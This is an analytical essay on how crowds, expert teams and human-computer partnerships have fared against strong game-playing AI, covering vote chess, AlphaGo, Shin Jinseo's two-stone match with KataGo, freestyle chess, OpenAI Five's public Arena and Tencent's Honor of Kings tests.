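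Some of the 143,000 voters may have broken the rule against engines, and nobody could check that many people. But any engine would have rejected 5...Bc5 at once, so the third of voters who chose it can't have been using one. A few people posting engine analysis in the discussion could have influenced the result more than thousands who used engines only to choose their own votes.

Carlsen's earlier games against voting crowds had mixed results. According to TarjeiJS in *Magnus Vs. The World Hits 100,000 Participants, Breaks All-Time Record*, he drew with readers of the Norwegian news site Nettavisen in 2002, when he was 11, and checkmated the Norwegian public in 34 moves on television in 2014, when he was world champion. Anand also drew with more than 5,000 Chess.com members, but he was playing 19 other opponents at the same time. In *World Champ Draws Match vs World!*, a report on that game,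 Rensch suggested, based on earlier vote games, that the crowd's strength was above 2650. By the Elo formula, a side rated 2650 should score about 81% against an international master rated 2400.

The next big crowd had the chance to show this when, from 30 September 2025, it played Levy Rozman, an international master known as GothamChess on his very popular YouTube channel. Chess.com had expected Carlsen to beat the World easily, but *Announcing GothamChess Vs. The World Starting September 30* was more cautious about Rozman, who was clearly weaker. The World played White from the usual starting position and cast 988,000 votes. Rozman checkmated it at the end of November.

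The vote repeatedly went against the coaches. TarjeiJS reports in *GothamChess Checkmates 225,000 Players In Largest-Ever Online Chess Game* that Mattson complained of a "capturing fever" that the team's discussion could not cure. At move 16 the voters narrowly rejected a pawn push that the coaches opposed, but they played it one move later, giving Rozman's knight a strong square. The coaches then won enough support for 18.h4, a creative pawn move that revived the position, but it won by only 17 votes. An average move drew about 24,000 votes, enough for chance alone to easily shift the margin between two leading moves by a hundred or more, so the result was practically down to chance. Three moves later the crowd fell into a trap and never recovered.

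Judit Polgar, the strongest woman in chess history, beat another crowd in early 2026, more than a decade after she retired. She checkmated the team of over 77,000 players, again advised by Mattson, in 27 moves. In *Judit Polgar Crushes The World, Checkmates 77,000 Players In 27 Moves* (TarjeiJS), she attributes the result to one natural-looking mistake in the opening, giving up the centre of the board. She found the crowd's strength hard to judge because players rated anywhere from 400 to 2100, and sometimes higher, can make that mistake.

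Clawitter's prediction has therefore done badly so far. The largest crowd lost to the weakest of these opponents, which fits the theory, since extra voters only make the crowd's favourite move more certain to win the vote. Extra voters could still help indirectly if some were strong analysts whom the others followed. But these open games had different voters, openings and coaches, so their results can't isolate the effect of crowd size.

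### Experiments with voting, and votes against engines

A controlled experiment would have the same people choose moves in the same positions, first alone and then by vote. In 2017 Lessel, Vielhauer and Krüger built a system that could support such comparisons. In their study, *CrowdChess*, 12 people played together on a live video stream against a deliberately weakened Stockfish. The players submitted their moves privately so that they would not simply copy one another, though they could still talk in the public chat.

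They could also vote on how to combine their suggestions. Three of the six methods were votes: a plain plurality, one weighted by each player's record of good moves, and one weighted by how often each player had agreed with the majority. The other three let one player decide, either the one with the best record, the one who agreed most with the rest, or one chosen at random. Full-strength Stockfish scored every suggestion, and each score raised or lowered that player's expertise weight by up to two points.

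The participants preferred the expertise-weighted vote to a plain plurality, and did not let the best player decide alone. This is close to what the theory recommends for a group with unequal skills, but their preference does not show how much stronger the vote made them. That would be hard to measure from these games, because the group could change its voting method between moves, and the opponent became stronger after each loss and weaker after each win. The expertise weights also gave the humans some engine help, since players whom Stockfish had rated highly had more influence on the next move.

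*Wisdom of the Crowd* measured the effect of voting more directly, in a small test with programs. Eight engines voted on every move against Stockfish, with ties going to the first move in alphabetical order. They won eight games, drew one and lost one. That 85% score corresponds to an advantage of about 300 Elo points, although ten games give only a rough estimate. Voting works best when the voters make different mistakes, as engines written by different people may. Thousands of amateurs who overlook the same reply would not benefit in the same way. The eight engines were also strong players, and their combined calculation may account for some of the gain.

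There appears to be no published result from a mass vote against a top engine in which the humans had no engine help, though people have tried to organise one. A group on the free chess site Lichess formed to play Stockfish by vote. Its page, Lichess' *Vote Chess*, promises that more votes will mean better moves, but leaves out the assumptions Condorcet needed to reach that conclusion. Members of a chess server on the chat service Discord also began a game with one vote a day, and *Discord vs Stockfish* appeals for more players while the game is still in its opening. Any such contest would be hard to police because Stockfish is free and every voter can run it at home. If a few people posted its recommended moves in the discussion, the group could end up playing Stockfish's moves instead of its own.

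## Small teams of experts, with and without computers

A few strong players working together at one board avoid the main problems of an open vote, because each can follow the others' reasoning and a player with a good idea has to persuade only four or five people. They may still share the same blind spots, since they learned the game in similar ways. In the clearest test of such a team against a superhuman program, held in China in 2017, the team lost.

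### Five champions against AlphaGo

On 26 May 2017, the day before Ke Jie's last game against AlphaGo in Wuzhen, five Chinese world champions played the program as a team: Chen Yaoye, Mi Yuting, Shi Yue, Tang Weixing and Zhou Ruiyang. DeepMind had announced the game as a test of how well AlphaGo could adapt to their combined style.

The five could talk throughout the game. According to the American Go Association's *AlphaGo Pair and Team Go wrap up* (2017), which draws on DeepMind's own report, they also had a study board for trying out variations. This is an advantage because a professional playing alone has to work through variations in his head. The same account describes the team's mood as light-hearted and its play as "very balanced". AlphaGo won by resignation.

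The players and observers did not agree that playing as a team had made the game easier. Chen enjoyed the novelty but told Google (2017) that the format needed a lot of coordination. According to the International Go Federation's *Go summit in Wuzhen to keep going*, playing five against one put more pressure on the humans, who never created a chance in 254 moves. A balanced style may also have been a disadvantage. Five people who must agree will tend to drop an unusual move that only one of them likes, and an unusual move had won Lee Sedol his only game against AlphaGo the year before.

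The five champions' single loss to AlphaGo can't show whether conferring helped them. Suppose AlphaGo was 500 Elo points stronger than each of them, so that any of them alone would have scored about 5%. If conferring made them 200 points stronger, they would have scored about 15%, so a loss would have been likely either way. The result is still some evidence against the idea that five champions together could match AlphaGo.

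### Lee Sedol's night of study

After his second loss to AlphaGo in 2016, Lee reportedly studied through the night with several fellow professionals, including Park Jung-hwan, then Korea's top-ranked player, and Hong Min-pyo. They had little to work with because AlphaGo was not available to the public. They could examine its published games but could not test ideas against it. By contrast, the four poker professionals who pooled their notes against the program Libratus in 2017 had many thousands of hands to examine.

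The study session is hard to connect with Lee's win. He lost the third game, the first after the session, and won the fourth. AlphaGo was leading the fourth game until move 78, when Lee wedged a stone between two of AlphaGo's. 羊城晚报's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026) describes the move as beyond what AlphaGo had calculated and says AlphaGo then made a string of elementary errors. The session may have influenced the kind of game Lee aimed for, but it can't have supplied the move, which depended on a position nobody had seen before that afternoon.

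Lee did not find a method he could repeat, since he lost the fifth game. Three months later, Aja Huang of DeepMind said the team had fixed the problem and that AlphaGo would now answer move 78 correctly. In a later interview with Google Korea, reported in Asia Business Daily's *It Felt Like Playing Tennis Against a Wall*, Lee said AlphaGo had none of the rhythm he was used to sensing in an opponent.

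### Why a head start measures more than an even game

A handicap can reveal an improvement in the weaker side that would be hard to see in even games against a much stronger opponent. If the weaker side gets a head start big enough for it to win half its games, an improvement worth 200 Elo points would raise its score from 50% to 76%, and about 20 games would usually be enough to notice it. The size of the head start also measures the gap between the sides in stones and points of territory, units that Go players understand.

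Nobody seems to have measured a team of professionals this way. The closest evidence is Shin Jinseo's match against KataGo in Seoul in July 2026, which he won 2–1 with two extra stones. Shin played alone, so the match gives a baseline for the best individual but no direct evidence about teams.

KataGo ran on four Nvidia RTX 3090s, graphics cards made for home computers, and had far less time than Shin. Under the rules, Shin could resign only if he was at least 30 points behind on the board or had lost a large group of stones.

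Estimates of the head start range from about 17 to 18.5 points. In an even game, Black moves first and White receives compensation, called komi, which most players now put at about 7.5 points. In this match, White's komi was only half a point, mainly to prevent a draw. Black also had two stones on the board before White's first move. Nate Morse, an American Go teacher whom Lantz interviewed about the match in *go lives*, counts this head start as about one and a half moves, worth 18 to 18.5 points at the start of a game.

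观察者网 gave Shin a 99% chance of winning at the start of the third game. Such figures normally come from a program and are based on Black continuing to play about as well as the program does. Morse says that human professionals with the same two-stone head start lose about 90% of their online games against FineArt, a strong Chinese program, though these are casual games with a minute per move. Shin had never won a practice game against AI with two stones, only with three.

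### How Shin prepared, and how the games went

Shin has probably practised against Go programs more than almost anyone. He spends over ten hours a day with them, according to 羊城晚报, and 37.5% of his moves match the program's first choice, compared with an average of 28.5%. He chose the two-stone terms himself. He told 부산일보, a newspaper in his home city of Busan, that he was somewhat afraid of the match when he agreed to it but grew more confident as he prepared.

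| Game | Moves | Result | Points Shin gave up from an 18.5-point lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July | 245 | Shin resigned | All of them |
| 19 July | 290 or 299 | Shin won by 4.5 | 14 |
| 21 July | 221 | Shin won by 11.5 | 7 |

In the first game, KataGo's second stone, at move 3, made Shin's preparation useless. It approached his corner from an unusual distance, and he said afterwards that he had even wanted to ask for a restart when he saw it. He had hoped to keep a lead of about 13 points into the middle of the game and then hold on. Instead he played cautiously and gradually lost ground. At move 90 he made a slight error, and KataGo's reply left him no choice but to try to kill a white group in the centre. Hong Min-pyo, now the coach of Korea's national team, was commentating and immediately said that a win was almost impossible. The attack failed, and Shin resigned after 245 moves, as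 이 (2026) reported in *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*.

Morse suspects that the surprising move came from a special handicap mode. He says the developers trained KataGo against a copy of itself that could examine fewer future moves, and the stronger copy learned to set problems that its opponent would not have time to solve. However, he understood that the organisers had turned such features down for this match. KataGo's search is slightly random, so it could have played the move without the mode, but Morse thinks that is extremely unlikely.

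For the second game Shin chose an opening that settled as much of the board as possible early, leaving less for the stronger side to fight over. Shin played the "flying dagger", a long and treacherous corner sequence that Chinese players name after Mi Yuting, one of the five in Wuzhen. The sequence is hard to work out at the board, but Shin had learned the answers beforehand from KataGo itself. Morse thinks KataGo greatly overestimated how much the complications would trouble Shin, because it has no information about what its opponent has memorised.

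KataGo counterattacked in the middle of that game, and 羊城晚报 quotes Shin as saying that for a time he thought he was losing. He survived the fight and played the endgame accurately. 천 (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, counts 290 moves, nine fewer than 羊城晚报 reports, and calls Shin the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game.

The third game had no great battle. KataGo changed its opening, and both sides took territory quietly until Shin attacked at move 80. This gave him a large framework of stones from the top edge to the centre, and he turned most of it into territory. He told 부산일보 that by move 100 he was already sure of winning. According to 이데일리's *"AI 흉내보다 내 바둑 뒀다"...카타고 2연승 거둔 '인간 최강' 신진서* (2026), he said he had played his own Go instead of imitating AI and would like harder terms next time. He did not exploit KataGo's known weakness with encircled groups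 in any of the games.

### How large the gap is

Shin's two wins in three games would be surprising if his chances had been no better than those of professionals in the casual games against FineArt. With a 10% chance in each game, he would have won at least two of three only about 3% of the time. With a 25% chance, it would have been about 16%, and with an even chance, 50%. So some combination of the long time limit, the preparation, Shin's own strength and KataGo's restricted settings probably made a difference. Three games are too few to separate these causes, or to distinguish a 40% chance of winning from a 70% one.

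Morse says he doesn't believe that Shin could have played KataGo closely without extra stones, even by moving first and giving no komi. Morse's own calculation suggests that Shin could have, because he gave up only seven points in the third game, slightly less than normal komi.

The subtraction fails because a player with a large lead plays differently. Shin deliberately accepted small losses to simplify the position, so the seven points include some he gave up on purpose, which makes him look weaker than he was. But the lead also let him decline fights he would have had to accept in an even game, where a player who keeps backing down falls behind. This makes him look stronger, and is probably the larger effect. Shin thinks even games are still too hard, and that humans struggle to hold out in them even at their best. He told 부산일보 that he did not think he had beaten AI, but that he was now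 sure the gap could be narrowed.

The match therefore suggests a gap of very roughly two stones when the best human has hours to think and the program has seconds on home hardware. Morse thinks KataGo is within one stone, or about 14 points, of perfect play. He bases this on how little the top programs gain from one another. This is only indirect evidence, because the programs may share mistakes that none of them can exploit.

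The sponsors plan to repeat the match every year against whoever is the top player, and may keep the two-stone handicap while letting KataGo think during its opponent's turns. If three or four professionals played as a team under the same conditions, the match would give the first real measurement of how much conferring helps.

### What conferring would have to fix

Go players distinguish reading, or working out a sequence of moves, from judgement, or deciding whether the resulting position is good. Morse believes that Shin read at least as well as KataGo in all three games. Shin's weakness was judgement, since he could read out two lines that left him ahead, one by seven points and the other by nine, and be unable to tell which was which. At 18, after losing to the Korean program HanDol, he had similarly told Aju News that there was "a big difference in judgment".

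Colleagues with a study board help most with reading, which means working out sequences of moves. One may find a reply that the others missed, and once he shows it on the board they can all check it. Judgement is harder to pool. If five professionals all misjudge a position slightly in the same way, discussion will make them more confident but no more accurate. A crowd is limited in the same way when its members all find the same bad move attractive.

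Many of the errors are also too small to notice. Black plays about 120 moves in a 240-move game, so an average loss of 0.15 points per move uses up an 18-point lead. Professionals would hardly call a 0.15-point loss a mistake. A colleague might have caught Shin's error at move 90 in the first game, but probably not the dozens of slight losses before it. If this is right, conferring should help most in sharp positions, where a single oversight decides the game, and least in the slow games that Shin found safest.

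A team could correct its judgement by consulting a program. Shin did this at home when he learned the flying dagger, but he was alone during the game. Chess players have also used programs during games.

### Players with programs

Kasparov promoted the idea as "advanced chess" in 1998, when he and the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov played a match in León, Spain, each with a computer beside him. In his 2010 essay *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov recalls that he had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but the match with computers ended 3–3. He explains that the computers cancelled his advantage in calculation. A computer that never overlooks a simple tactic gives more help to the player who overlooks more of them.

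In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament open to any combination of people and computers. Several grandmasters entered with chess engines. Hydra, a machine with special-purpose chess chips, also entered but did not reach the final, though it beat Michael Adams, one of the world's best players, by 5½–½ that same year. Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two American amateurs rated below 1700, won the tournament using three ordinary computers.

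Kasparov concluded that a weak human with a machine and a better process could beat a strong human with a machine and a worse process. A single knockout event is weak evidence for such a general rule, since a few games decide who advances. But Hydra also lost two correspondence games to Arno Nickel, a German correspondence grandmaster who used commercial engines and had days to think about each move. Correspondence players have time to question an engine's first answer, which matters much more in their games than calculating quickly.

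The people in these teams helped by guiding the engines, and rarely by outplaying them move by move. They ran several engines and looked closely at positions where the results differed. They also directed the search by playing a candidate move, having the engine analyze the new position, and going back if its evaluation changed. An unaided engine of that time spread its search over many lines and could stop just short of the move that mattered. People could also prepare openings that led to positions the opponent's engine evaluated wrongly. Cramton and Stephen were good at this work, which a chess rating does not measure.

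DeepMind tried a much stricter partnership in Wuzhen on the same day as the team game. Two professionals, Lian Xiao and Gu Li, each alternated moves with their own copy of AlphaGo, and Lian's side won. Because both sides had the program, the game can't show whether a human improved it. The format also forced the human to choose every second move, including moves where the program would have done better alone. A freestyle player could accept the engine's choice nearly every time and step in only where it seemed doubtful.

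### Why the human share shrank

How much a person can help by overriding the engines depends on how often the engines are wrong. If two engines each choose a losing move in 4% of positions, independently, then exactly one is wrong in about 7.7% of positions and both are wrong in only 0.16%. A person who studies the disagreements and picks the right engine three times out of four cuts the team's error rate from 4% to about 2.1%.

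| Each engine's error rate | Engine alone avoids a losing error for 40 moves | Team avoids one for 40 moves |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 20% | 43% |
| 0.2% | 92% | 96% |

The person more than doubles the share of games without a losing error when the engines are weaker, but the same skill adds only four percentage points when they are stronger. In practice the skill also declines with stronger engines, because the positions where two very strong engines still disagree are the hardest for a human to judge. Someone who picks the right engine only half the time adds nothing, and someone who picks it less often makes the team worse.

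The international correspondence chess federation allows engines, so top-level games are played between human-computer teams, with days for each move. Players still choose the openings and decide which lines their engines should analyse for longer. They also look for positions that an engine rates as winning but in which it can't make progress. But their opponents' engines are about as strong and find a defence to nearly everything, so the great majority of games in recent world championship finals have been draws.

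The draws don't prove that the humans contribute nothing. Chess is probably a draw with perfect play, so even a very good team could not win unless its opponent made a mistake. A fairer test would enter an engine with no human operator in the same tournament, with the same hardware and time per move. If the engine scored as well as the people, a player who consults Stockfish for days before every move would be no harder to beat than Stockfish running alone for the same time.

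## Thousands of public attempts against OpenAI Five

In April 2019, the AI company OpenAI let the public play against its Dota 2 program, OpenAI Five, for four days. More than 3,000 human teams played over 7,000 games and won 42 of them. Dota 2 teams always have five members, so the humans couldn't outnumber the program within a game. Their advantage was that they could make thousands of attempts and share what they learned.

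### How Dota 2 and OpenAI Five work

In Dota 2, two teams defend bases in opposite corners of a square map. Each player controls one hero, a character with its own abilities, and a team wins by destroying the ancient, a large structure in the enemy base. Small soldiers called creeps, which no player controls, march from each base towards the other along three paths, or lanes. Players earn gold by killing creeps and spend it on items that strengthen their heroes. Each team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings. A game lasts about 45 minutes.

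Heroes who stay together are dangerous in a fight, but they leave most of the map unguarded. A team that expects to lose fights can avoid them and split-push, which means sending heroes down separate lanes to attack undefended buildings.

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes the program as five copies of the same neural network, each controlling one hero. All five received nearly the same information, plus a signal indicating which hero each copy controlled. Seven or eight times a second, each copy took in about 16,000 values describing the visible part of the game and returned one action. The program reacted to events in 217 milliseconds on average, slightly faster than the typical human's 250. It also received everything visible on the map at once, while a human has to move the camera to see it all.

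The network learned by self-play, with 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. It earned rewards for winning and for smaller successes such as collecting resources. By April 2019 it had played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota, according to OpenAI (2019).

OpenAI simplified the game by limiting the program to 17 of the 117 heroes and excluding items that let a player control several units at once. Programmers also wrote fixed scripts for some tasks, including the order in which heroes bought items. OpenAI spent several weeks training with up to 25 heroes, but the program's play with the added heroes had reached only about the 95th percentile of human players when time ran out. Any claim that Five was superhuman therefore applies only to the 17-hero game.

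### From two losses to a win over the champions

On 5 August 2018, Five won two games out of three against a team of players from the top 0.05%, four of whom had played professionally. OpenAI (2018) reports that the humans won the third game after the audience deliberately chose bad heroes for the program.

Later that month Five lost to professionals at The International, the game's world championship, in Vancouver. The Brazilian team paiN Gaming, one of the 18 best in the world, beat it in about 51 minutes, and a team of Chinese stars beat it in 45. In both games the program had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes.

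A rule change may have contributed to Five's losses at The International. In the earlier games, every hero had its own invulnerable courier, a unit that delivers items. These couriers kept Five's heroes supplied with healing items, so they could keep attacking when they would normally have had to retreat. At The International, each team had a single courier that could be killed, and Five had trained under this rule for only six days. OpenAI nevertheless wrote in *The International 2018* (2018) that it did not think the change had caused the losses.

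OpenAI then trained the program for much longer, using eight times as much computation in total. The new version won 99.9% of its games against the one that had lost in Vancouver, but the games used the latest edition of Dota 2, which only the new version had trained on. On 13 April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. OpenAI also announced that the program had beaten three other professional teams 2–0 in private.

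Eight wins in a row are less conclusive than they look, because a program that wins 70% of its games has about a 6% chance of such a run. OG was also no longer the best team in the world, and the machine-learning researcher Alex Irpan noted that one ranking placed it 11th. A commenter in a Reddit discussion started by the pseudonymous writer gwern pointed out that professionals had little reason to practise with only 17 heroes, because the tournaments that paid them used the full game.

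### Four days open to everyone

OpenAI called its public test the Arena. It ran for 78 hours, from the evening of 18 April to midnight on 21 April, Pacific time. Its stated purpose was to find out how far Five was exploitable or could "otherwise be reliably beaten". Anyone could play against the program, or alongside copies of it in a separate cooperative mode.

The program was frozen throughout the Arena. During the event, David Farhi of OpenAI said in a Reddit question session that the team had exported a fixed version a few days earlier and did not plan to replace it. A Reddit player quoted by Packt Hub expected this to decide the contest: "the bots are locked, they are not learning, but we humans are."

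Berner and colleagues count 3,193 teams and 7,257 competitive games, of which Five lost 42 (0.58%). They count 3,140 abandoned games as wins for Five. Many teams gave up when they were losing, and some left right after choosing heroes, before the main game began. A few probably left for technical or personal reasons.

If we leave out the abandoned games, humans won 42 of 4,117, or 1.0%, and the Elo gap falls from about 890 points to about 800. This slightly overstates how well the humans did, because teams were more likely to finish a game they were winning. Both gaps are for the average public team, so they don't measure Five's lead over the best professionals.

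Humans first won in the 459th game, six hours and nine minutes after the Arena opened, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*. Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, won that game in 45 minutes with 34 kills to 24, amid allegations that the human side cheated. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reports that only three teams had won by the end of the first 1,000 games.

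Published counts of the players differ. OpenAI thanks 39,356 people from 225 countries in its paper, but the day after the event closed it tweeted a count of 30,937, in a tweet reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019). Both totals appear to include the cooperative mode, which was more popular. WIN.gg puts the number who played against the program at 15,019. This fits well with 3,193 teams of five (15,965 places) if some people played for more than one team.

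The number of winning teams is uncertain. OpenAI's paper gives 29, and The Verge's *Feeble humans prove no match for OpenAI's Dota 2 gods* gives 22. Engadget reports that one team won ten games and three others won three in a row. If so, those four teams had at least 19 of the 42 wins. That leaves at most 23 wins for other teams, so at most 27 teams could have won, fewer than the 29 in OpenAI's paper.

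The counts of 22 and 29 winning teams may differ because some teams changed players. GamesBeat reports that 115 different players won at least one game, but 22 fixed teams of five would have only 110 members, so at least one team must have changed a player between wins. The count of 29 may include a team again each time its line-up changed. On either count, fewer than 1% of teams won a game.

### What luck can explain

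The distribution of the 42 human wins is more informative than their number. If every game had the same 0.58% chance of a human win, some wins in 7,257 games would be practically certain, so the total alone doesn't show that anyone had worked out how to beat Five.

| Result | Probability if every game had a 0.58% chance |
|---|---|
| No win in the first 458 games | 7% |
| Three wins or fewer in the first 1,000 games | 17% |
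| Three wins in a row by any team | At most 0.14% |
| Ten or more wins in 50 games by any of the 3,193 teams | About one in a billion |

The slow start is only weak evidence that humans improved during the Arena. Even if their chance of winning each game had stayed constant, they would have waited as long as 458 games for a first win about one time in 14. If the three teams that had won by game 1,000 had each won once, the humans' success rate roughly doubled afterwards, from 0.3% to 0.6%, but luck could easily explain that too.

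Luck can't account for the streaks. If luck alone decided which games teams won, the probability of winning three given games would be about one in five million. Even if each of the 7,257 games could have begun such a run, the chance of seeing one anywhere in the Arena would be only about one in 700, yet several teams won three in a row.

Ten wins by one team are far less likely. The calculation in the table allows every team 50 games, which is generous, since the most dedicated player spent just under 30 hours against the program. At the average win rate, a particular team would have about three chances in ten trillion of winning ten games, and the chance that any of the 3,193 teams would do so is about one in a billion. The team with ten wins must have had a much better chance than average.

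### Stronger players, practice or an exploit

The winners were stronger than average. GamesBeat reports that their average matchmaking rating, Dota 2's measure of individual skill, was 6,500. OpenAI put 5,000 at about the 95th percentile, so the typical winner was well inside the top 5%. Most held Immortal, the game's highest rank. The overall human win rate of 0.58% therefore combines thousands of teams with almost no chance and a few with a reasonable one.

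This can explain most of the single wins, including Alpha Red's, but it does not easily explain one team's ten wins. A team with a 5% chance in each game, almost nine times the average, would win ten games out of 50 only about once in 6,000 tries. If the ten wins came in a row, as ONE Esports reports, the team must have been beating Five regularly by then. It would need to win about 74% of its games to have a one-in-twenty chance of that streak, and about 93% to have an even chance. The world champions had just lost both their games to nearly the same program, so general skill at Dota is an unlikely explanation.

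Practice probably helped. Teams that won at least once won 24% of their games. If that is their combined record, they played about 175 games, or six to eight each, while the other teams played little more than two each. WIN.gg reports that teams repeated whatever had worked because they knew they would face the same version of OpenAI Five every time.

However, a team that plays eight games is more likely to win one by luck than a team that plays two, so we would expect winners to have played more even if nobody learned anything. The 24% is also inflated because it leaves out every team that never won. To measure learning, we would need each team's results in order, to see whether they improved over time.

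The ten-win team's play suggests that it had found an exploit. ONE Esports describes how the team consistently split-pushed, avoiding group fights, where Five was strongest, and attacking buildings elsewhere. The players also killed Five's creeps before they reached the human base. In Dota 2, buildings take much less damage when no enemy creeps are nearby, so Five's heroes could reach the base but not easily destroy it.

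The humans used invisibility to escape ambushes and to attack buildings before slipping away. They also bought items that do extra damage to buildings. Five was slow to defend its ancient, so the humans could destroy it quickly once the way was open. A team wins by destroying the enemy's ancient, however many fights it has lost, so the humans could win this way even though Five was better at nearly everything else.

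Five's training may explain why this worked. Its heroes relied heavily on large group battles, and in self-play its opponents did the same. Przemysław Dębiak of OpenAI wrote during the Reddit session that Five underestimated how strong a push by all five of its heroes was against humans, because it had only played itself. Self-play would also have given it little practice against opponents who avoided fights for a whole game. This is an inference from the training method, and nobody seems to have tested it directly.

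The restricted pool of 17 heroes probably made the exploit harder to carry out. In the discussion gwern started, another commenter observed that split-pushing was the usual answer to early group attacks, but that the pool excluded the heroes best suited to it. The ten-win team had to use the strategy without them. More teams might have managed it with the full set of heroes, although Five would also have had to train against those heroes.

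Some of the weaknesses were already known. PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros*, about the August 2018 games, describes humans escaping through invisibility and the program placing wards, items that let a team watch part of the map, in useless spots. OpenAI was aware of both problems. In the Reddit session, its staff said that warding was still much worse than they had expected and that a script decided when heroes bought wards. The ten-win team could start from the knowledge that invisibility worked, but it still had to build a complete way of winning around it and execute it against an opponent that punished mistakes very quickly.

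### Why the method did not spread

Players discussed Five's weaknesses in Reddit threads and on dedicated chat servers, so others could have heard about the method. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told GamesBeat that the community had catalogued "every weakness", but that nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that works against hand-coded bots.

The results support Brockman on this point. Only 115 of the roughly 15,000 people who tried won a game, and most of them held the highest rank. If ordinary players had been able to copy the method, hundreds of teams would have won and the winners' average rating would have fallen. Knowing to split-push does not enable a casual player to do it against five well-coordinated heroes.

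Brockman also went much further, saying the result gave OpenAI more confidence that it could make future AI systems robust and hard to subvert. But one team apparently found a way to beat Five repeatedly, and a system that one group can break whenever it likes is unsafe to rely on, even if thousands of other people fail to break it. The Arena also lasted only 78 hours, which limits what anyone can conclude from the other players' failures.

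In the months after the Arena, OpenAI trained a second network, Rerun, from scratch under the final rules. Berner and colleagues report that Rerun won over 98% of its games against the final version of Five, an Elo advantage of almost 700 points. Five was therefore highly exploitable in the game-theoretic sense, since some way of playing beat it nearly every time. But Rerun needed two months of large-scale training, so its success does not show that humans could have found an equally good strategy.

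### Was four days long enough?

Before the Arena opened, Irpan predicted that somebody would find a "cheese" strategy, meaning an unorthodox trick, that the program handled badly. He based this partly on OpenAI's earlier one-against-one Dota bot, which had beaten professionals but lost to tricks found by visitors to a tournament. He also thought every professional team would try to beat the program, because a team that won consistently would get a lot of publicity and one that lost could keep quiet. He expected the number of people trying to matter more than their skill.

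His prediction about the trick was roughly right, though what the ten-win team did was not easy. He seems to have been wrong about scale. Thousands of attempts by average players achieved almost nothing, and a few very skilled people got the wins. Scale helped mainly by attracting those people, as the World team's open bulletin board had done in 1999.

Irpan also recorded what Johan Sundstein, the OG player known as N0tail, predicted right after the team's loss. Sundstein was sure that OG would win at least one of five further games, and believed that after 50 games it would be winning very reliably. He thought the program had exploitable flaws in how it dealt with vision (what each team can see of the map). The ten-win team's use of invisibility fits that view well.

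Hardly anyone in the Arena played close to 50 games, which at 45 minutes each would have taken more than 37 hours, about half of the time available. The average player spent two and a half hours against Five, enough for three or four full games, and the average team played just over two games. Most of the 7,257 games were therefore first or second attempts by people who had no time to learn from them. A hundred teams playing 70 games each would have produced nearly as many games and would have better tested whether humans can learn to beat a frozen program.

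Sharing a method also takes time. Somebody has to discover it, win often enough to be believed and explain it, and then five other people have to practise it together. A team that heard about split-pushing on the third day had perhaps a day left to learn it. The Arena showed that Five had no weakness an ordinary team could use at once, but it was too short to show how well strong teams could have done after a few weeks of practice. OpenAI retired Five as a competitor when the Arena closed.

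### A larger test in Honor of Kings

A year later the Chinese company Tencent ran a public test in Honor of Kings, with almost 90 times as many games. Honor of Kings is a mobile game with the same basic design as Dota 2, but with a smaller map and shorter games. Tencent trained its program by self-play to use 40 heroes, and did not restrict items or other rules once a match had started.

The program played 642,047 matches against the public between 1 and 5 May 2020 and won 627,280, according to *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Human teams won the other 14,767, or 2.3%. Tencent admitted only players around the game's highest rank, let them play as often as they liked, and offered winners an honorary title and in-game rewards.

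| | OpenAI Five Arena, 2019 | Honor of Kings, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Matches | 7,257 | 642,047 |
| Human wins | 42 | 14,767 |
| Human success rate | 0.58% | 2.3% |
| Matches for an even chance of one win | About 120 | About 30 |
| Elo gap | About 890 | About 650 |
| Who could play | Anyone | Top-ranked players |

The smaller Elo gap doesn't mean that Tencent's program was weaker than Five. The Arena let in thousands of teams with almost no chance of winning, which lowered the humans' average. If OpenAI had admitted only players of the highest rank, humans would surely have won more than 0.58% of the games.

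The 14,767 wins also don't show that players had found a weakness. If humans had a constant 2.3% chance of winning each match, luck and ordinary skill would produce about that many. As in the Arena, we would need to know whether the wins were scattered or came mostly from a few groups that kept winning. The low overall win rate does make a widely shared exploit unlikely. If the matches were spread evenly over the five days and every human win came on the last day, humans would still have won only about 11.5% of that day's matches. But a few hundred players could have been winning regularly without much effect on the overall rate.

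Tencent had also tested an earlier program in one-against-one matches at the ChinaJoy trade fair in 2019. Players needed a ranking in the game to take part, and anyone who won received a phone worth $600. The players won 4 of 2,100 matches, or 0.19%, according to *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019).

Professional teams had more time with the 40-hero program than the public did. They played it every week from 13 February to 30 April 2020, and Tencent encouraged them to use their best heroes and try different strategies. They won 2 of 42 matches, or about 5%, but with so few matches their real chance of winning could have been anywhere from under 1% to about 16%. They would have had enough time to study the program's games and prepare something new, but they had only about four matches a week in which to try their ideas.

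## AlphaStar's anonymous games on the StarCraft II ladder

In July 2019, three months after OpenAI's Arena, DeepMind began testing its StarCraft II program, AlphaStar, against the public. Unlike Arena players, who knew which program they faced and could play it as often as they liked, AlphaStar's opponents didn't know when they were playing it and couldn't ask for another game. The test measured the program's strength against people playing normally, but gave them almost no chance to study it together.

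### StarCraft II and the first matches

StarCraft II is a real-time war game, usually between two players. Each player starts with a small base and a few workers, who gather resources to pay for buildings and armies. A player who loses every building loses the game. The three races, Protoss, Terran and Zerg, each have their own units and strategies. As in Dota 2, much of the map is hidden, so players must scout to learn what the opponent is making. No army is best against everything, and a player who sees an attack coming can build the units that beat it.

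The game also rewards speed. Professionals make more than 300 actions a minute with a mouse and keyboard, and can see only one screen of the map in detail at a time. AlphaStar received a list of units directly from the game and sent commands straight back, so its results depend heavily on the limits DeepMind placed on its speed and view.

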